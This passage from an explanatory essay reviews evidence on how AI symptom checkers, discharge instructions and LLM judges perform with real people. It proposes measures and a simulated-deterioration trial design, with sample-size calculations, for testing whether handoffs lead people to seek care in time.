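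A likely reason is that a language model reads the whole case and passes on its details clearly, while a person may mention a headache but forget a stiff neck. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

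A developer cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents never completed the hardest tasks with simulated users but completed 30.8% of them with people in the US. On tasks they completed 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical test. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

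### Trials with newer models

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time the models they tested were old. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but are unsure whether better models will help users or merely widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what people get from it. Newer models do better when tested alone, though even GPT-5.5 missed some warning signs in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.

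Better interviewing should recover some of the lost information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five Google agents. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked questions to draw out more information. Accuracy was on average 27.6% higher with the agents that asked questions. It made little difference whether they followed standard medical questions or chose their own.

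In that study, an agent counted as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one that the user later reported getting from a clinician. The result shows that questions help an agent understand the user. The other half of the problem, that people overlooked correct suggestions, remains unresolved because the result does not show that users understood the agent.

Other recent studies also don't report results for the whole chain. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults an AI tool for preparing for medical appointments. Clinicians rated the conversations, and users of the structured versions more often said they felt prepared, but they said so right after the chat, before the appointment. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI help with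 an ordinary internet search. According to its registry entry, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published.

One study did look at behaviour. According to a summary by Xi (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Cotte and colleagues examined both what people intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and the care they actually sought. They concluded that the checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This covers the first decision about care, but not the later one that escalation conditions are for, when the person is at home and something changes.

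### What discharge interventions do to return visits

Hospitals have more experience of measuring the later links, usually by counting how many patients come back. The results are mixed.

*The effectiveness of interventions to reduce adverse outcomes among older adults* (Conneely, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review, which combines the findings of existing reviews. It covered nine reviews and 29 randomised trials of help for older people leaving emergency departments, about a fifth of whom return within 30 days. None of the interventions affected return visits. But most of them consisted of assessments, referrals and case management, and many reviews did not describe the usual care given to the comparison groups. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether clearer instructions would help.

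*Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* (Becker, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2021) combined 19 randomised trials with 3,953 patients and found significantly fewer readmissions among those who received extra explanation or teaching. Ten of the trials concerned advice about medicines. Many of the patients had been in hospital with a long-term illness and knew their diagnosis, unlike someone who goes home with an unexplained pain.

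The individual trials show how loosely the links can be connected:

- In Spain, two half-hour sessions on managing pneumonia were followed by readmission of 5% of patients, compared with 17% of those without the sessions.
- In Croatia, counselling raised the share of patients who took their medicines as prescribed from 54% to 89%. Six of the counselled patients were readmitted, and five of the others. With so few readmissions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.
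- In Oman, patients who had a pharmacist's help suffered 27 preventable adverse drug events, compared with 59 in the other group, but readmissions did not differ significantly. Counting readmissions alone would have missed this benefit.

Automated messages, like the follow-up calls at the US county hospital, are promising but unproven, and they have even less evidence behind them. In *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, Trabilsy, Genovese and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies, only one of which reported emergency return visits. In that trial, by Shuen and colleagues, 251 patients received usual care, a follow-up call or a text message. Return visits were more than 50% lower with calls and texts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The callers reached 55% of their group after 48 hours, and only 34% of the text group responded.

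A fall in return visits may not be the right goal. ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of teach-back in the emergency department* (2020), the registry entry for the Dutch study in Nijmegen, lists return visits as the main outcome, with the hypothesis that teach-back might reduce them. But a patient who has learned to come back if the pain moves ought to be more likely to return when it does. Successful teach-back could reduce needless visits and increase necessary ones, so the total could rise or fall.

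### Counting the right returns

Suppose 1,000 people go home with each of two handoffs. In both groups, 20 people deteriorate and 100 return.

| | Handoff A | Handoff B |
|---|---|---|
| People who return | 100 | 100 |
| Returned after deteriorating | 18 | 6 |
| Returned without deteriorating | 82 | 94 |
| Deteriorated and stayed at home | 2 | 14 |
| Share of deteriorating people who return | 90% | 30% |
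| Needless returns per warranted return | 4.6 | 15.7 |

The return rate is 10% for both handoffs, but handoff B leaves seven times as many people at home with a worsening illness. If ten fewer people made needless visits under B, its return rate would fall to 9%, and a hospital trying to reduce returns would choose B, even though it is more dangerous.

Three measures would show the difference:

- *The share of deteriorating people who return in time.* Clinicians should set the time limit in advance for each problem. For possible appendicitis it might be a few hours, and for a slowly swelling ankle a few days.
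- *Needless returns per warranted return.* This shows what the extra safety costs patients and staff.
- *Delay.* This is the time between the first sign of deterioration and the moment the person seeks help.

An average delay can mislead if it includes only people who came back. The six who returned after handoff B might all have arrived within an hour, while the other 14 never came. A better measure is how long it took for half of *all* the deteriorating people to return, which never happened with handoff B.

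These measures require researchers to find out what happened to people who stayed away. Hospital records miss anyone who went elsewhere or died at home. Home visits to everyone, as in the Ethiopian trial, avoid this problem.

Researchers also need to define deterioration independently of the handoff they are testing. Otherwise, a handoff that named no warning signs could never be counted as missing one. Reviewers should not know which wording each person received, and they should judge each decision by what the person could notice at the time. If the man's pain moved to the lower right, he made the correct decision by going to hospital, even if the scan was normal.

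The same measures apply to an agent's work. A software team could record the share of faults that reviewers caught before those faults caused damage, the number of unnecessary checks per fault found, and how long it took someone to undo the switch after the first failed refund.

### Readability scores and AI judges

Following up with people is expensive, so evaluators may score the text instead. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with human ratings. Their framework, SAFE-Triage, evaluates AI tools that assess how urgently patients need emergency care. They tried it on GPT-5.2 with a structured prompt and on a tool that used a statistical model and mostly yes-or-no questions, which a language model worded.

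Two critical care doctors and two postgraduate students without medical training rated the tools' output for 40 cases drawn from hospital records. A separate test of 10,030 cases compared the tools' urgency levels with those triage nurses had recorded.

| | Prompted model | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher means easier) | 72.9 | 87.0 |
| Clarity according to doctors, out of 6 | 5.98 | 4.96 |
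| Clarity according to students, out of 6 | 5.70 | 5.30 |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |

The tool that scored better on the readability formula was the one both groups found less clear, and it under-triaged more than twice as often as the other. Some under-triage was unavoidable because the tools, unlike the nurses, had no access to the patients or their vital signs. Across individual cases, readability was almost unrelated to the doctors' ratings of clarity, with a rank correlation of −0.006, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

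Heerschap and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the output. In absolute value, its correlations with the doctors' ratings averaged 0.19 for each tool, and those with the students' ratings averaged 0.09 and 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, did about as well. The correlations may be low partly because the doctors were generous. When nearly every answer gets 6 out of 6 for clarity, there is little variation for a model to match. The doctors also knew which tool had produced each answer.

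Both AI judges agreed with the doctors that the prompted model was better overall, so they may be able to identify the better of two tools even though they are unreliable at finding a single tool's bad answers. They did better when they had a clinician's answer to compare against. When GPT-5.2 judged whether the rule-based tool's recommendations were appropriate, having that answer raised its correlation with the doctors from 0.31 to 0.73. Developers could therefore have clinicians write reference answers for common complaints before automating the scoring.

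The doctors and students also disagreed with each other, with correlations of 0.13 and −0.12 for the two tools. Clinicians are therefore poor substitutes for patients when judging what patients find clear, and two healthy students may not be good ones either.

### A test of what people do

A developer could test the later links without putting anyone in danger by having people pretend to have an illness for two days. Suppose 600 adults agree to take part and install an app.

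1. *Randomise the wording.* Everyone reads that they have a mild stomach ache and should stay at home. Half get only the signs to watch for. The other half also get a threshold, a deadline and a place to go.
2. *Plant a change.* The app sends updates at times nobody can predict. Half of each group eventually deteriorate: "It's 11 pm. Every cough since 10 has made you wince." The rest get a harmless change, such as a rumbling stomach. The updates should not repeat the handoff's exact words, because real symptoms don't arrive labelled.
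3. *Record what people do, and when.* They can wait, reread the advice, ask the assistant, call a GP or go to hospital. Going to hospital means 20 minutes on a waiting screen, since people would otherwise choose it every time to be safe.
4. *Ask what they remember.* This comes last, because an earlier question would remind them. It separates people who forgot the condition from those who knew it and decided to wait.

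The design produces all three measures because the researchers know who deteriorated and when. It also shows at which step the handoff failed. If people remember the escalation condition but stay at home, a clearer summary is unlikely to help, and the developer should look at what deters them from going.

The main weakness of the test is that participants only imagine being in pain. Bean and colleagues note that their own participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Fear might make real patients seek care sooner, while a long drive or a sleeping child might keep them at home. The test is therefore better suited to choosing between two wordings than to predicting how many patients would return. Researchers could then try a wording that does well in a trial with real, low-risk handoffs and full follow-up.

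Researchers can use a real fault to test how well an agent hands over its work. They could give developers a working copy of an online shop and a report from the agent that changed it, then make refunds start failing the next afternoon. They would record which developers noticed, how long it took them, and whether they used the instructions for undoing the agent's changes.

### How many people a test needs

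Planting the deterioration also makes the test much smaller. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies it to invented rates.

| What researchers compare | Rates | People in each group |
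|---|---|---|
| Timely action after a planted deterioration | 60% and 75% | 150 |
| The same, when only 2% of people deteriorate naturally | 60% and 75% | 7,500 |
| A serious harm that the better wording halves | 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 | 94,000 |

The study in the first row needs 150 deteriorating people in each group, plus the same number of people with harmless changes, for a total of 600 participants. The study in the second row needs as many deteriorating people, but researchers would have to follow 50 times as many handoffs to find them. The third row is optimistic because it assumes that better wording halves the number of cases of serious harm, which few wording changes are likely to do. If the better wording prevented a quarter of the cases, each group would need about 440,000 people.

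An AI company could reach those numbers more easily than a hospital, since ChatGPT Health alone has reached millions of users, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. Learning what happened to those users would be harder. Of the 13,917 people in the *SymptomAI* study, only 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Many of the others may never have seen a clinician, but a company that knew only about the people who replied could miss the worst outcomes, as the Ugandan text messages showed.

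Small trials can also make a handoff look safer than it is. If nobody in a group of *n* people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 600 real handoffs without a serious harm, a developer could rule out a rate much above 1 in 200, but at that rate a service with a million users would still seriously harm 5,000 of them.
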